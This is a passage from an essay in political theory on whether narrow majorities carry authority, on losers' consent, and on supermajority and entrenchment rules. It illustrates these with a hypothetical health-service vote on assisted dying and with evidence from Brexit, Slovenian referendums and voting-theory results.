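If a decision denies some people equal standing, the size of the majority behind it makes no difference to its authority. A large majority may be more dangerous than a small one, because it can mistreat the minority for years without risking defeat. Anyone who wants courts to protect minorities should therefore expect to need them after lopsided votes as well as close ones.

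Assisted dying is a harder case because people disagree about whether anyone's rights are being violated. On Waldron's view, a majority of 520 out of 1,000 voters has the same authority as a majority of 900, since the reason to comply is respect for fellow citizens who disagree. The losers' claim is hard to dismiss as eccentric when nearly half of the voters agree with them. But the same would have been true of the winners' claim if they had narrowly lost, so a close vote does not establish a right for either side.

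The margin matters more in a court. Judges who overrule a popular vote cannot appeal to the equality of citizens, so they have to rely on being better placed to judge what people's rights are, and a five-to-four split is weak evidence that they have judged correctly. If five judges out of nine struck down the ban on assisted dying, the 520 could reasonably ask why one judge's vote should outweigh their margin of forty. A unanimous court would have a better answer. Yet the sterilisation case is a strong reason not to require unanimity, or even five votes out of seven, before a court can protect anyone. The patients in that home went unprotected because the court was one vote short, and no later ruling could give those who were sterilised back their ability to have children.

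## Whether losers accept close results

Even a court or majority that has authority needs people to treat its decisions as binding. If most of the 480 treated the ban on assisted dying as void, managers would have to police every hospice, and the next vote would settle even less. Political scientists call the losing side's acceptance of a result "losers' consent", and surveys can test whether it depends on the margin.

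In 2017 Turkish voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wanted. He compared the result to football, where a 1–0 win counts as much as a 5–0 win. The Norwegian political scientist Sveinung Arnesen quotes this remark and disagrees, arguing that a small majority on a low turnout leaves a parliament with less power to carry out the decision.

### Experiments with imaginary referendums

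Arnesen and three colleagues first tested this in Norway, which had rejected EU membership in two referendums, the second by 52.2% to 47.8% in 1994. *Conditional Legitimacy* (2019) reports a conjoint experiment, a type of survey in which researchers describe an imaginary case and randomly vary several of its features at once. Respondents read about a referendum on EU membership in which the turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side varied, and said whether the government should follow the result. Because these features were assigned at random, people who read about a narrow result were otherwise much like people who read about a wide one, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the margin.

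In general, most people thought the government should follow the result. But Arnesen reports that the share ranged from virtually everyone to only a quarter, depending on the three features. People who read that their own side had lost were much less likely to see the result as a mandate, whatever the turnout and the size of the majority. They also needed a larger majority than the winners did to accept the result.

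The team then ran experiments on representative samples in six European countries, with 17,956 respondents. Arnesen reports in *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* that margin and turnout are separate dimensions of a majority, and that how acceptable a given combination is depends on the context of the referendum. People also found an unwanted change harder to accept than an unwanted status quo. *By What Authority?*, a conference paper on a similar experiment, describes a comparison of three EU members with three non-members. The change would be leaving the EU for members and joining it for non-members, so a bias towards the status quo in both groups couldn't be explained simply by people liking or disliking the EU.

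The ban on assisted dying ends an existing service. If the same bias applies, the 480 will find their defeat harder to accept than the 520 would have if they had lost just as narrowly. Defenders of neutrality would not want the voting rule to reflect that difference, since the rule would then favor supporters of the existing policy merely because it exists.

*Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern across seven countries and links it partly to a fear of "false majorities". For example, the winning side may have more supporters than the losing side among people who voted, but not among everyone entitled to vote. The table shows what share of nonvoters would have to favour the losing side for this to happen.

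| Result | Turnout of 40% | Turnout of 72% | Turnout of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | Over 51.3% | Over 55.1% | Over 61.3% |
| 55–45 | Over 53.3% | Over 62.9% | Over 78.3% |
| 60–40 | Over 56.7% | Over 75.7% | Impossible |

A 60–40 victory on a turnout of 40% is barely safer than a 52–48 victory on a turnout of 72%. Anyone who fears a false majority therefore has good reason to look at both margin and turnout, and some countries require a turnout quorum by law for this reason. But the risk of a false majority is the same whichever side you are on, so it cannot explain why losers want a larger majority than winners do. The 480 who lost also can't complain about turnout, because all 1,000 people voted.

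Arnesen also suggests a psychological explanation. People who are unsure treat the majority's opinion as a clue to the right answer, and they find it uncomfortable to disagree with most of their neighbours. A 900 to 100 vote would put more of this pressure on the losers than a 520 to 480 vote. That might make them accept the ban more readily, but their discomfort is not a reason to think the ban has more authority.

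An imaginary referendum also leaves out most of what makes losing hard. Respondents have not spent months campaigning, no politician is telling them that the other side cheated, and the result doesn't affect them. They say what a government should do, not what they would do themselves. A doctor might think the health service should disregard a narrow vote but still obey the ban once it was in force. Opinions about EU membership may also be a poor guide to a moral question. Someone who believes that the service is killing people may not care much whether turnout was 72% or 85%.

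### The Brexit referendum

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU by 51.9% to 48.1%, on a turnout of 72%. The referendum law set no threshold, and the government had sent every household a leaflet promising to implement whatever voters decided.

The month before the Brexit referendum, Nigel Farage, a prominent Leave campaigner, told the Daily Mirror that a 52–48 result would be "unfinished business by a long way", whereas a two-thirds majority for Remain would end the matter. He expected Leave to lose, but when it won 52–48, he celebrated the result as the country's independence day. William Oliver Healey, a Leave supporter who also expected to lose, started a petition for a second referendum if the winning side got less than 60% on a turnout below 75%. Almost nobody signed it before the vote. After Leave won, it gathered more than four million signatures, and Healey complained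 that Remain supporters had hijacked it. The government rejected the petition.

Arnesen wondered whether calls for a second Brexit referendum would have been as loud after a larger majority or a turnout of 85%. His Norwegian results suggest they would have been quieter, but he cautions that the study provides no direct evidence about Brexit.

Few of the losers in the Brexit referendum have come to agree with the decision. YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit 10 years since the referendum* (2026) found that 89% of Remain voters still think leaving was wrong and 6% think it was right. Among Leave voters, 64% stand by the decision, but 23% now think it was wrong. The public was evenly split at first and leaned towards "wrong" by the start of 2019. Support for the decision recovered when the country left in January 2020 and again a year later, but at least half of the public has called it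 wrong since July 2022. In 2026, 30% thought it was right and 57% thought it was wrong.

Disappointed expectations explain part of this. In 2017, 57% of Leave voters expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall, according to *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, from the think tank CER. By 2024, most Leave voters felt those expectations had not been met.

None of these figures measures acceptance, because people can think a decision wrong and still treat it as binding. Their views on how to reverse it are better evidence. YouGov's *If the government decides to rejoin EU* found that people in every voting group want a referendum before any return to the EU. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called rejoining without one "unthinkable" (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Says Rejoining EU Without Referendum Would Be ‘Unthinkable’*, 2026). Many who think the country made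 a mistake in 2016 apparently think that a government may not undo it without asking the voters again, though some people may want a referendum because they hope to win it.

It is unclear how a vote on rejoining the EU would go. *Majority of Brits would vote to rejoin the EU in referendum re-run* (Barber, 2026) reports an October poll in which 52% would vote to rejoin and 27% to stay out. Among those who chose a side, that is almost exactly the two-thirds majority that Farage once said would settle the question. But earlier that year, YouGov found that support for rejoining fell from 55% to 35%, with 43% opposed, if Britain had to give up its old exemptions from EU policy.

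The polling company Ipsos has asked whether David Cameron, the prime minister at the time, was right to hold the referendum. This question comes closer to showing whether people judge a procedure by its result. The share saying he was right fell from 66% just before the vote in 2016 to 43% in May 2026, while the share saying he was wrong rose from 24% to 38%, according to Ipsos' *The Brexit vote 10 years on*. The table, based on figures from Ipsos (2026), groups people by how they voted at the previous general election.

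| Party | Right to hold it, June 2016 | Right to hold it, May 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 57% | 33% | −24 |
| Labour | 59% | 36% | −23 |
| Conservative | 78% | 65% | −13 |
| UKIP (2016) and Reform UK (2026) | 93% | 70% | −23 |

UKIP campaigned to leave the EU, and Farage has led both it and Reform UK. UKIP voters were the most enthusiastic about holding a referendum even before the vote, so people seem to favour a procedure that might get them what they want. But losing cannot fully explain the later fall in approval, which was as steep between UKIP and Reform voters as among Labour voters. Nearly half of the public told Ipsos that Brexit was going worse than they had expected, which may have lowered some people's opinion of the referendum. The comparison is rough because each row contains different people in the two years. Someone can also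 regret that a referendum took place while thinking that the government had to honour it.

### A Slovenian result that changed overnight

On 11 October 2026 Slovenians voted in an advisory referendum on whether to abolish the compulsory fee that funds RTV, the public broadcaster. That evening, with over 99% of the ballots counted, abolition led by 50.28% to 49.72% (Mladina, *Rezultati po preštetih glasovnicah*, 2026). By the next morning it trailed by 49.96% to 50.04% (Glas Slavonije, *Na slovenskom referendumu odbijeno ukidanje rtv pretplate*, 2026).

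Ten days later, Primorske novice's *Tudi po današnji posodobitvi izidi referendumov nespremenjeni* (2026) reported 462,088 votes for abolition and 464,947 against. The margin of 2,859 was smaller than the 2,920 invalid ballots on that question. Turnout was 54.8%, so if nonvoters had favoured abolition by even 50.2% to 49.8%, most of the electorate would have wanted it.

People who thought on Sunday evening that the majority had settled the matter had no obvious reason to change their minds on Monday, when the lead had changed sides. But politicians on both sides emphasised the results that suited them. According to HRT's *Janša* (2026), the prime minister, Janez Janša, promised to carry out the consultative results as soon as possible. In the other two consultative votes, which had gone his way, about 60% wanted to make welfare recipients do community work and about 55% wanted to stop citizens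 of non-EU countries from voting in local elections. The opposition leader, Robert Golob, pointed to the binding vote, in which 51.36% had rejected a law extending parliament's powers of inquiry, and said that the government lacked the public's trust.

The commentator Željko Urumović (2026) argued in *Tesna zmaga kot politično breme* that one extra vote is enough to win, and that the winners may try to put their policy into effect but may not do whatever they like. Voters had endorsed general ideas, he wrote, and some might change their minds once they saw whom a law would affect. He suggested that the government was perhaps lucky to have lost the vote on the broadcasting fee. His advice is sensible for consultative votes, which leave the details open, but less helpful for the 1,000, who voted on whether to stop providing assisted dying, not on a general idea that managers could soften later.

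### Defect or disappointment

Losers were less willing to accept a result even in experiments where the referendum was imaginary and nobody could have cheated. Low acceptance among losers is therefore common after fair votes too, so it is weak evidence that a vote was unfair. Suppose that 240 of the 480 losers said the ban did not bind them. This would be almost no evidence of unfairness if about half of losers usually say so after a fair vote, but it would need an explanation if only a tenth usually do.

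Doubts among the winners are much better evidence of a flawed vote than doubts among the losers. If 100 of the 520 people on the winning side said that the campaign had misled voters, they would be questioning a result they wanted. Refusal to accept a result is also more worrying when it comes mainly from a persistent minority, because the group may be objecting to a long record of defeats.

For everyone else, a good test is whether the complaint would be equally valid if the other side had won. *The Democratic Legitimacy of the 2016 British Referendum on EU Membership* (Kroger, 2019) assesses the Brexit vote by who was allowed to take part, how clear the choice was, how much good information voters had, and the quality of the debate. All of these can be judged without knowing who won. For example, most EU citizens living in Britain had no vote, which would also have been true if Remain had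 won. But the complaint that 51.9% was too small is weak when it comes from someone who knew the rules and would have been content with 51.9% for Remain.

Losers may be right about a defect they noticed only after losing. They have more reason than the winners to look for one, just as convicted defendants have more reason than acquitted ones to look for mistakes in a trial. Their motive is a reason to check the complaint carefully, but it doesn't show that the complaint is wrong.

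Refusal should not count as a defect in the result, because that would give losers a reason to refuse. If the ban took effect only when at least half of the 480 losers said they accepted it, any 241 of them could cancel the result, giving 24.1% of the voters a veto. Losers who would have accepted the ban reluctantly would do better to say they rejected it, so their answers would no longer show what they were willing to accept. The rule would also favour whichever side was less willing to compromise, because a side that rejected every defeat could block every result against it, while results against a more accepting side would stand.

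A government can still take refusal into account. If hundreds of doctors were going to defy the ban, the health service might reasonably delay it to avoid chaos on the wards. But each such concession, even when it is the wiser choice, encourages the next group of losers to make the same threat.

Losers have less to gain from refusing to accept a result if they must still persuade other voters. Slovenians backed assisted dying in a consultative referendum in 2024. Parliament then passed a law to allow it, but voters rejected that law in 2025. The law's opponents had not accepted the first result, and they forced the second vote with the support of 46,000 people, according to JURIST. That was less than 3% of the electorate, so they still had to persuade other voters to reject the law.

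## How supermajority rules work

A community can require more than a simple majority before it acts, instead of trying to persuade the losers of a close vote to accept the result. If the health service had a 60% rule, the ban on assisted dying would need 600 of the 1,000 votes. With only 520, the ban would fail and the service would continue to offer assisted dying.

Now suppose the service already has the ban and the 1,000 are voting on whether to lift it. They hold the same opinions as before, so 480 vote to lift the ban and 520 to keep it. This time the 480 lose, and they would lose even if another 110 people joined them, because 590 votes are still too few. The difference is the default option, the outcome that stands if no proposal reaches the required share.

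In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. In California, a simple majority was enough to amend the constitution, and in 2008 52.3% of voters ended same-sex marriage there, less than six months after the state's supreme court had recognised a right to it. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg describes both votes in *Counting the Many* and thinks the losers had grounds for complaint in each. A 60% rule would have defeated the California ban, but once the ban was in the constitution, the same rule would have made it harder to repeal.

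### Choosing the default

In a criminal trial, acquittal is the default, and few people object, because most think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Goodin and List argue that anyone who proposes a supermajority rule must give a similar justification, since otherwise the rule favours one option for no reason. They cite the philosopher Brian Barry's complaint that the status quo often could not get the required majority either. In the health service vote, for example, continuing would win under a 60% rule with 48% support.

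The obvious default is whatever the service does now. Patients and staff have made plans on that basis, and sudden changes are disruptive, though this is a better argument for giving notice of a ban than for requiring eighty more votes. Keeping the current policy as the default also means that two health services whose voters hold identical opinions could have opposite policies for decades, merely because one started providing assisted dying before it adopted the rule.

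A moral principle could set the default instead. Someone who thinks a public body should restrict people's freedom only with wide agreement will want the service to continue unless 60% vote to stop it. Someone who thinks a public body should help to end lives only with wide agreement will want the service to stop unless 60% vote to continue it. Both principles are reasonable, but choosing between them requires much the same judgement as voting on the ban. People who disagree about whether a defendant is guilty can still agree on the presumption of innocence, but the 1,000 share no similar principle.

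### Two kinds of supermajority rule

A supermajority rule doesn't need a default. Goodin and List distinguish the familiar asymmetrical rule, in which only one option needs the larger share, from a symmetrical rule, in which both do. In the notation of May's theorem, a vote to stop is 1 and a vote to continue is −1. Let s be the sum of the votes and k the required margin.

| Rule | Stop: f(v) = 1 | Undecided: f(v) = 0 | Continue: f(v) = −1 |
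|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | s > 0 | s = 0 | s < 0 |
| Asymmetrical supermajority | s ≥ k | Never | s < k |
| Symmetrical supermajority | s ≥ k | −k < s < k | s ≤ −k |

With 1,000 voters, a 60% rule requires a margin of 600 − 400, so k is 200. The health service vote gives s = 40. That means stopping under simple majority rule, continuing under the asymmetrical rule, and no decision under the symmetrical one. (A negative k in the asymmetrical rule would make stopping the default.)

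Both supermajority rules give a minority a veto. Under the asymmetrical rule, any 401 people can block the ban, but it takes 600 to block continuing. Goodin and List prove that under any rule that always picks either the leader or a default, making it easier for one side to block makes it harder for the other. Under the symmetrical rule, any 401 people can block either option.

They also prove that no voting rule can combine three properties:

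- neutrality, so that the rule treats both options alike;
- a veto for some group smaller than half;
- a decision whenever one side has more votes than the other.

The 520–480 vote shows why. Suppose any 401 people can block the ban. The 480 opponents can then block it, so the result is not "stop". If the rule is neutral, any 401 people can also block continuing. The 520 supporters of the ban can do that, so the result is not "continue" either. The vote is therefore undecided, even though one side is ahead by 40 votes.

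Simple majority rule gives no minority a veto, the asymmetrical rule is not neutral between the options, and the symmetrical rule does not guarantee a decision. Goodin and List would use simple majority rule unless there is a reason to give some minority a veto. If there is, they would use the asymmetrical rule where one option deserves a presumption in its favour, and the symmetrical rule otherwise. On this advice, people who want more than a bare majority on assisted dying but can't agree on a default should choose the symmetrical rule.

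### The same choice about standards of proof

Requiring a larger majority can also be a way of requiring stronger evidence. In Condorcet's model, if each voter is 51% likely to judge correctly and both answers are equally likely at the start, the 520–480 vote makes it 83% likely that the ban is right. That is enough for someone who wants to follow the more probable answer, but someone who wants to be 95% sure before acting would need a larger majority.

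Goodin and List find a second trilemma here. No rule can apply the same standard of proof to both answers, set that standard well above "more likely than not", and still reach a decision whenever one answer is more likely than the other. If both answers need a 95% probability of being right, neither stopping, at 83%, nor continuing, at 17%, meets the standard, so nothing is decided even though stopping is more likely to be right. Civil courts give up the high standard and go by the balance of probabilities, while criminal courts give up equal treatment, since the defence need not prove innocence.

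For the remaining combination, Goodin and List imagine a mild drug for a mild complaint. The state licenses the drug if the evidence makes it 90% certain that it works, and prohibits it if the evidence makes it 90% certain that it does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops may sell it as a folk remedy without official approval. This works because there is a sensible option between approval and prohibition. A health service could likewise tolerate assisted dying in private clinics without providing it, but for the service's own patients that would be the same as stopping, which is what the 520 voted for.

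If c is the standard of proof and p is each voter's chance of being right, the required margin is the smallest whole number greater than

log(1/c − 1) ÷ log(1/p − 1)

If c is 0.95 and p is 0.51, the required margin is 74 votes, or 537 to 463. A 60% rule requires a much larger margin of 200 votes, which would make the ban about 99.97% likely to be right. The strength of the evidence depends on the margin, not the share, so the same 60% in a committee of ten, six votes to four, would make a ban only 52% likely to be right.

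The model can also justify an asymmetrical rule if one answer is more likely at the start. If years of experience with assisted dying make it 60% likely, before the vote, that the service should continue, then at p = 0.51 a margin of 12 is enough to make stopping the more likely answer. The ban's margin of 40 easily exceeds that. Requiring a margin of 200 would be justified only if the odds in favour of continuing began at about 3,000 to 1. These figures assume that voters are independent. If they voted in blocks of ten, as in Hawthorne's calculation, a 60% vote would amount to a margin of only twenty blocks, and starting odds of about 2.2 to 1 would be enough. So there may be an evidential case for a 60% rule, but it depends on how far the voters influenced one another, which nobody knows precisely.

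### What to do when nothing is decided

The health service can't wait until 60% of its members agree. Goodin and List quote the political scientist Douglas Rae, who invites anyone who thinks a decision on the legality of abortion can be postponed to explain this to a pregnant woman. In the meantime, she is either allowed to have an abortion or not, and a dying patient is in the same position.

An undecided election can also benefit some groups over others. In Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, a candidate needed the votes of more than half of all registered voters in the constituency to win. Turnout was low and many seats stayed empty, which in effect helped the Communist Party and the old ruling elite.

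A symmetrical rule therefore needs a way to break ties. Letting the existing policy win ties would turn it back into an asymmetrical rule, and giving one person the casting vote would treat voters unequally. Goodin and List prefer to decide the question by a separate procedure, and they describe two.

In judicial extrapolation, judges work out what follows from principles that have already won a large majority. Suppose that 670 of the 1,000 agree that the service should do whatever is necessary to relieve the suffering of dying patients, and that 670 agree that this would sometimes require assisted dying. At least 340 people must accept both statements, and if they are consistent they also accept the conclusion that the service should provide assisted dying. So at most 660, slightly less than two-thirds, can reject it. In general, if an argument has t statements, including the conclusion,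 judges who rely only on premises with more than (t − 1)/t of the vote can't contradict an equally large majority.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because in this example the judges might order the service to provide assisted dying against the wishes of 660 people out of 1,000. Of those, 330 could accept the principle but deny that it requires assisted dying, while the other 330 agree that it does but reject the principle. Extrapolation is sensible for filling gaps in administrative law, for example by setting up an office that a statute mentions but never formally creates. It is badly suited to a contested moral constraint, because people often endorse a general principle until they see what someone else thinks it implies.

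The other procedure is subsidiarity, which leaves a question to smaller units when the larger one cannot settle it. Similarly, when appeal judges split evenly, the lower court's ruling stands. Subsidiarity determines who decides without favouring a particular outcome. In 1997, the US Supreme Court upheld state bans on assisted suicide and later declined to hear a challenge to Oregon's law permitting it, so each state could choose its own policy.

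The health service might cover two regions with 500 voters each. If the north votes 310 to 190 to stop and the south votes 290 to 210 to continue, the combined vote is 520 to 480 to stop. Letting each region follow its own majority would mean that 600 people live under the policy they voted for, a gain of 80 over a single policy for both regions. Neither option would get an advantage from being the default.

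Subsidiarity doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Many northern opponents of assisted dying will object to deaths in the south as strongly as to deaths at home, and a dying patient in the north may be too ill to travel. The regions also need their own voting rule. If they too require 60%, the south is still undecided, since only 58% of its voters want to continue. Someone must also decide how small the units should be. Goodin and List include private individuals among the lower levels that might decide. If each patient decides for herself, the service provides assisted dying to those who want it, and the 480 have won. Subsidiarity is neutral between the two sides only if they can agree that a region, rather than a patient, is the right unit.

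### The costs of acting and of not acting

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions she would win and lose. They did not treat simple majority rule as the natural starting point. A larger required majority makes it less likely that others will impose decisions that harm her, and under unanimity she can block any decision. But a larger majority also takes more time and bargaining to assemble. On their account, the best rule minimises the combined burden of harmful decisions and of reaching agreement.

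The table uses invented figures. It also includes the harm people suffer when a rule blocks a change they need, which Rae thought Buchanan and Tullock had neglected.

| Required share | Harm from unwanted decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total of these two | Harm from blocked changes | Total with blocked changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 60% | 32 | 36 | 68 | 36 | 104 |
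| 70% | 18 | 49 | 67 | 49 | 116 |
| 80% | 8 | 64 | 72 | 64 | 136 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The best threshold is about two-thirds if the calculation leaves out blocked changes, and one half if it includes them. Different figures would give a different answer, so the argument cannot show that any particular threshold is right until somebody has measured the actual losses.

It may not even point to a threshold in between. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2024) shows that Buchanan and Tullock get a single best majority because they assume that both cost curves are convex. In the table, for instance, each increase in the required share prevents less harm than the one before and adds more to the cost of agreement. If the curves are concave instead, the best choice may be unanimity or no collective decision, and some curves give several equally good majorities.

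Rae's objection is the more serious one for assisted dying. Buchanan and Tullock's argument suits people who mainly fear what a government might do to them, such as taking their property. But a patient who wants help to die suffers from the service's inaction if the service bans it. A frail patient who fears pressure from relatives is in a similar position if the service already provides assisted dying and a proposal to stop falls short of 60%. Counting only the harm from new decisions would ignore one of these patients, depending on the policy already in force.

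### Where the figure of 64% comes from

A theorem from 1988 seems to offer a specific number, which the cost argument lacks. It solves a problem that can arise when voters choose among many options. Suppose that ten hospital wards, with one vote each, are dividing a budget. Whatever the division, someone can propose taking one ward's share and splitting it among the other nine, and those nine will vote for it. Someone can then do the same to the new division, so the voting may never end and may return to the original division, which is called a cycle. Even a rule requiring a 90% majority would not prevent this.

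*Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) gives a similar example with a cake and reports a general result that Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979. If options can differ in d independent respects, a stable option is certain to exist only when overturning it requires more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. The ten wards' shares must add up to a fixed budget, so nine of them can vary independently and the required majority is over 90%.

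The economists Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) found in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that a much smaller majority is enough if voters are sufficiently alike. They assume, in the simplest case, that each person has a favourite combination of policies and likes other combinations less the further they are from it. They also assume that the favourites form a single broad cluster, without separate camps at opposite ends.

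Now consider the average of everyone's favourites. A rival proposal attracts only people whose favourites are closer to it than to the average, and all of them lie on the rival's side of a line through the average (or of a plane, if there are three dimensions). If the favourites lie evenly across a region with no dents in its boundary, that side can contain at most this share of the voters:

1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵈ

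As d grows, (d/(d + 1))ᵈ falls towards 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The share therefore rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, and never exceeds it. Rounding up gives 64%.

| Dimensions | Majority needed in general (Greenberg) | Largest share that can prefer a rival to the average, with evenly spread favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Over 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | Over 75% | 57.8% |
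| 10 | Over 90.9% | 61.4% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 63.2% |

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later proved that the average voter's favourite is still unbeatable under a 64% rule when the assumptions about the group are much more general.

None of this is a reason to require 64% in the health service vote. A cycle needs at least three options, and the 1,000 voters had only two: stopping, which won by 520 to 480, and continuing. Adding stricter checks as a third option would not necessarily create a cycle. If each voter ranks the three policies by how close they are to her own position on a scale from permissive to strict, the middle voter's favourite is a stable winner under simple majority rule. Cycles could arise if some voters preferred both extremes to the compromise, for example because they thought checks would burden honest patients without stopping abuse.

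The theorem's assumption of a single cluster is also doubtful for contested values, which often divide people into two camps. And stability may not require 64% even when many issues are involved. Crès and Ünver (2005) observe in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* that political parties bundle dozens of issues into a few ideological positions. In their model, this bundling lowers the majority needed for stability towards 50% as the number of issues grows. Crès and Tvede find that simple majority rule can also be stable if voters are unsure about many comparisons and support a change only when it is clearly better for them.

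### When a higher threshold weakens a minority

Supermajority rules can hurt the minorities they are reputed to protect, because a high threshold makes it harder for a minority to find enough allies to overturn a policy that already harms it. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule cites the political scientist Anthony McGann for this point in *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of Schwartzberg's book in The New Republic.

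McGann's point is easiest to see with a small group, such as an eight-member hospital board dividing new money. Three members want all of it to go to cancer care, three want it to go to maternity care and two want it to go to hospices. Given two possible divisions, each member prefers the one closer to what she wants.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a budget | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two of the groups together | No group on its own |
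| 6 | The cancer and maternity groups together | The cancer group or the maternity group |
| 7 | All three groups together | Any of the three |

When a budget needs five votes, the two hospice members are as useful as allies as anyone else. The three cancer members can form a majority with them instead of with the three maternity members, and so can bargain for their support. When a budget needs six votes, the hospice members can't help either group pass one, because three plus two is only five, and they can't stop the other six members from passing one. A budget that divides all the money between cancer and maternity care is then safe from change. When a budget needs seven votes, the hospice members can block changes, but so can each of the other groups, so if hospices had nothing when the rule was introduced, they will continue to get nothing.

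Schwartzberg gives the graver example of US senators using the filibuster to obstruct civil rights laws. The filibuster allows a minority of senators to prevent a vote, and ending one now takes three-fifths of the Senate. It protected the senators who opposed these laws rather than Black Americans, the minority that needed protection.

The conclusion that simple majority rule serves minorities better fails when a minority already has what it needs. If hospices had a third of the money and a change took seven votes, the two hospice members could protect that share. Under simple majority rule, the other six could take it away at the next meeting. The conclusion also requires something to bargain over. The hospice members gain influence because the other groups disagree and budgets can be adjusted. On a single yes-or-no question, a united bloc of 520 doesn't need the other 480 votes, so it has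 no reason to offer those voters anything.

The 480 would therefore have good reason to want a 60% rule before the vote, because it would have saved the service, and to oppose it afterwards. Once the ban is in force, they need to win over 21 people to lift it under simple majority rule, but 120 under a 60% rule. Vermeule concludes that the effect of supermajority rules on a minority depends on who the minority is and what the existing policy does to it.

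### Whether any threshold is principled

People who agree on a default, and on giving the losing side a veto, still have to choose a threshold, and Schwartzberg thinks they have no principled way to do it. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023), she regards the thresholds for convicting an impeached president (two-thirds of senators) and amending the US Constitution (three-quarters of states) as essentially arbitrary. The electoral reform in British Columbia would have passed under a 55% rule, and it is hard to say why 60% was the better choice.

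According to Schwartzberg's historical work, supermajority rules in papal elections replaced a hope of unanimity, since cardinals were fallible and might never all recognise the right candidate. The rules made decisions easier to reach. Their main use became restraining majorities only in the past two centuries or so, and Schwartzberg thinks they are badly suited to that task. In *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism* (2014), a chapter of her book, she adds that the minority with the veto is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable. She also objects in principle that citizens' judgements deserve equal respect, and a supermajority rule gives extra weight to the judgements of people who favour the default. She makes exceptions for juries and for a limited set of civil and political rights.

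One reply is that a threshold can reflect a view about which error is worse, and by how much. Suppose that an unwanted change harms each opponent r times as much as missing a wanted change harms each supporter. Changing the policy then does more good than harm if the supporters' share of the vote is greater than r/(1 + r). This threshold is 60% if r is 1.5, two-thirds if r is 2, and three-quarters if r is 3. A 60% rule therefore makes sense for someone who thinks an unwanted change is 1.5 times as bad as missing a needed one, but someone who thinks the reverse should by the same reasoning let 40% of voters pass the change. The 1,000 disagree about which error is worse, so they would also disagree about the threshold.

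Michael Rappaport, a legal scholar who defends some supermajority rules, offers a different reply in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*. He accepts that these rules violate neutrality but says this shows only that they need a justification. People who know they overeat are sensible to make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. Similarly, a legislature that overspends under pressure from special interests could require a 60% vote for spending laws. His argument is persuasive when people know which way the bias runs. On assisted dying, though, one side suspects that voters give in to fear of abuse, while the other suspects that they cling to an existing service. A threshold that corrected one bias would make the other worse. The argument also supports some extra requirement without showing how large it should be.

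Defenders of thresholds can add that many useful cutoffs are partly arbitrary. Nobody can prove that the driving age should be 17 rather than 16 or 18, but there has to be one. The comparison works only if people choose the threshold before they know whom it will help. If the health service adopted a 55% rule after a poll had put support for the ban at 53%, people would conclude that the rule was meant to block the ban.

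Simple majority rule is arguably less arbitrary, because it is the only threshold that treats both options alike and still decides whenever one side leads. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) examines which voting rules would survive if groups used them to vote on their replacement. If people expect future votes to be independent and evenly balanced, as in the Rae–Taylor theorem, then simple majority rule is the only survivor among rules that treat voters alike and never count support against an option. A group with any other threshold would vote to switch to it. However, a persistent minority has no reason to share those expectations. The paper also shows that if people judge rules more pessimistically, simple majority rule survives only in groups of three.

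Schwartzberg proposes what she calls complex majoritarianism, under which a simple majority could change the constitution, but only after public deliberation and a delay. Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this also favours the status quo, which was her complaint about supermajority rules. He is right that a delay helps the default option, but it doesn't give a minority a permanent veto. If the service required two simple majority votes a year apart, 501 people who held to their view would get their way at the second vote, whereas a 60% rule could block 599 people indefinitely. Even a year's delay may be too long, though, for a terminally ill patient who hopes the service will lift a ban.

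## Entrenched decisions, higher thresholds and second votes

A supermajority rule protects the losers by stopping a narrow majority from acting. A community can also protect them by letting the majority act but making sure that a later majority can undo the decision. The doctor who opposes the ban on assisted dying then has a reason to comply even if she is certain it is wrong. If twenty-one people change their minds, a new vote under the same rule will restore the service, and her opponents will owe her the same compliance they now ask of her.

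Entrenchment, which makes a decision harder to reverse than it was to make, weakens this reason. Suppose the 520 pass the ban and then use the same 520 votes to adopt a rule that lifting it requires 60% of the vote. Each vote to keep the ban would then count as much as one and a half votes to lift it, although all votes counted equally when the ban passed. The 480 could fairly complain that they had accepted defeat by a simple majority but would need 60% to reverse it.

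A majority can also entrench a decision without changing the voting rule. If the service closes its assisted dying unit and the trained staff find other jobs, a vote to reopen it might take years to have any effect.

### Harm that a later vote cannot undo

Being able to reverse a decision helps only people who will still be there for the next vote. Suppose a ban on assisted death prevents thirty patients a year from choosing one, and the 1,000 vote again after three years and lift it. By then, about ninety people will have died without the choice they wanted.

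Supporters of the ban can make the same argument about the opposite result, because a later vote can reverse either policy but can't undo the harm done in the meantime. If the service had continued and relatives had pressured two patients a year into asking for death, six people would have died wrongly before the next vote.

Keeping the current policy is therefore not always the cautious choice. Missouri voters reversed the state's near-total abortion ban in 2024, but that did not help women who had already had to continue a pregnancy. The presumption against change is more convincing when only the change is hard to undo. A province that leaves a country may never be able to return on the old terms, but if it stays, it can vote on independence again later.

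### The case for special majorities

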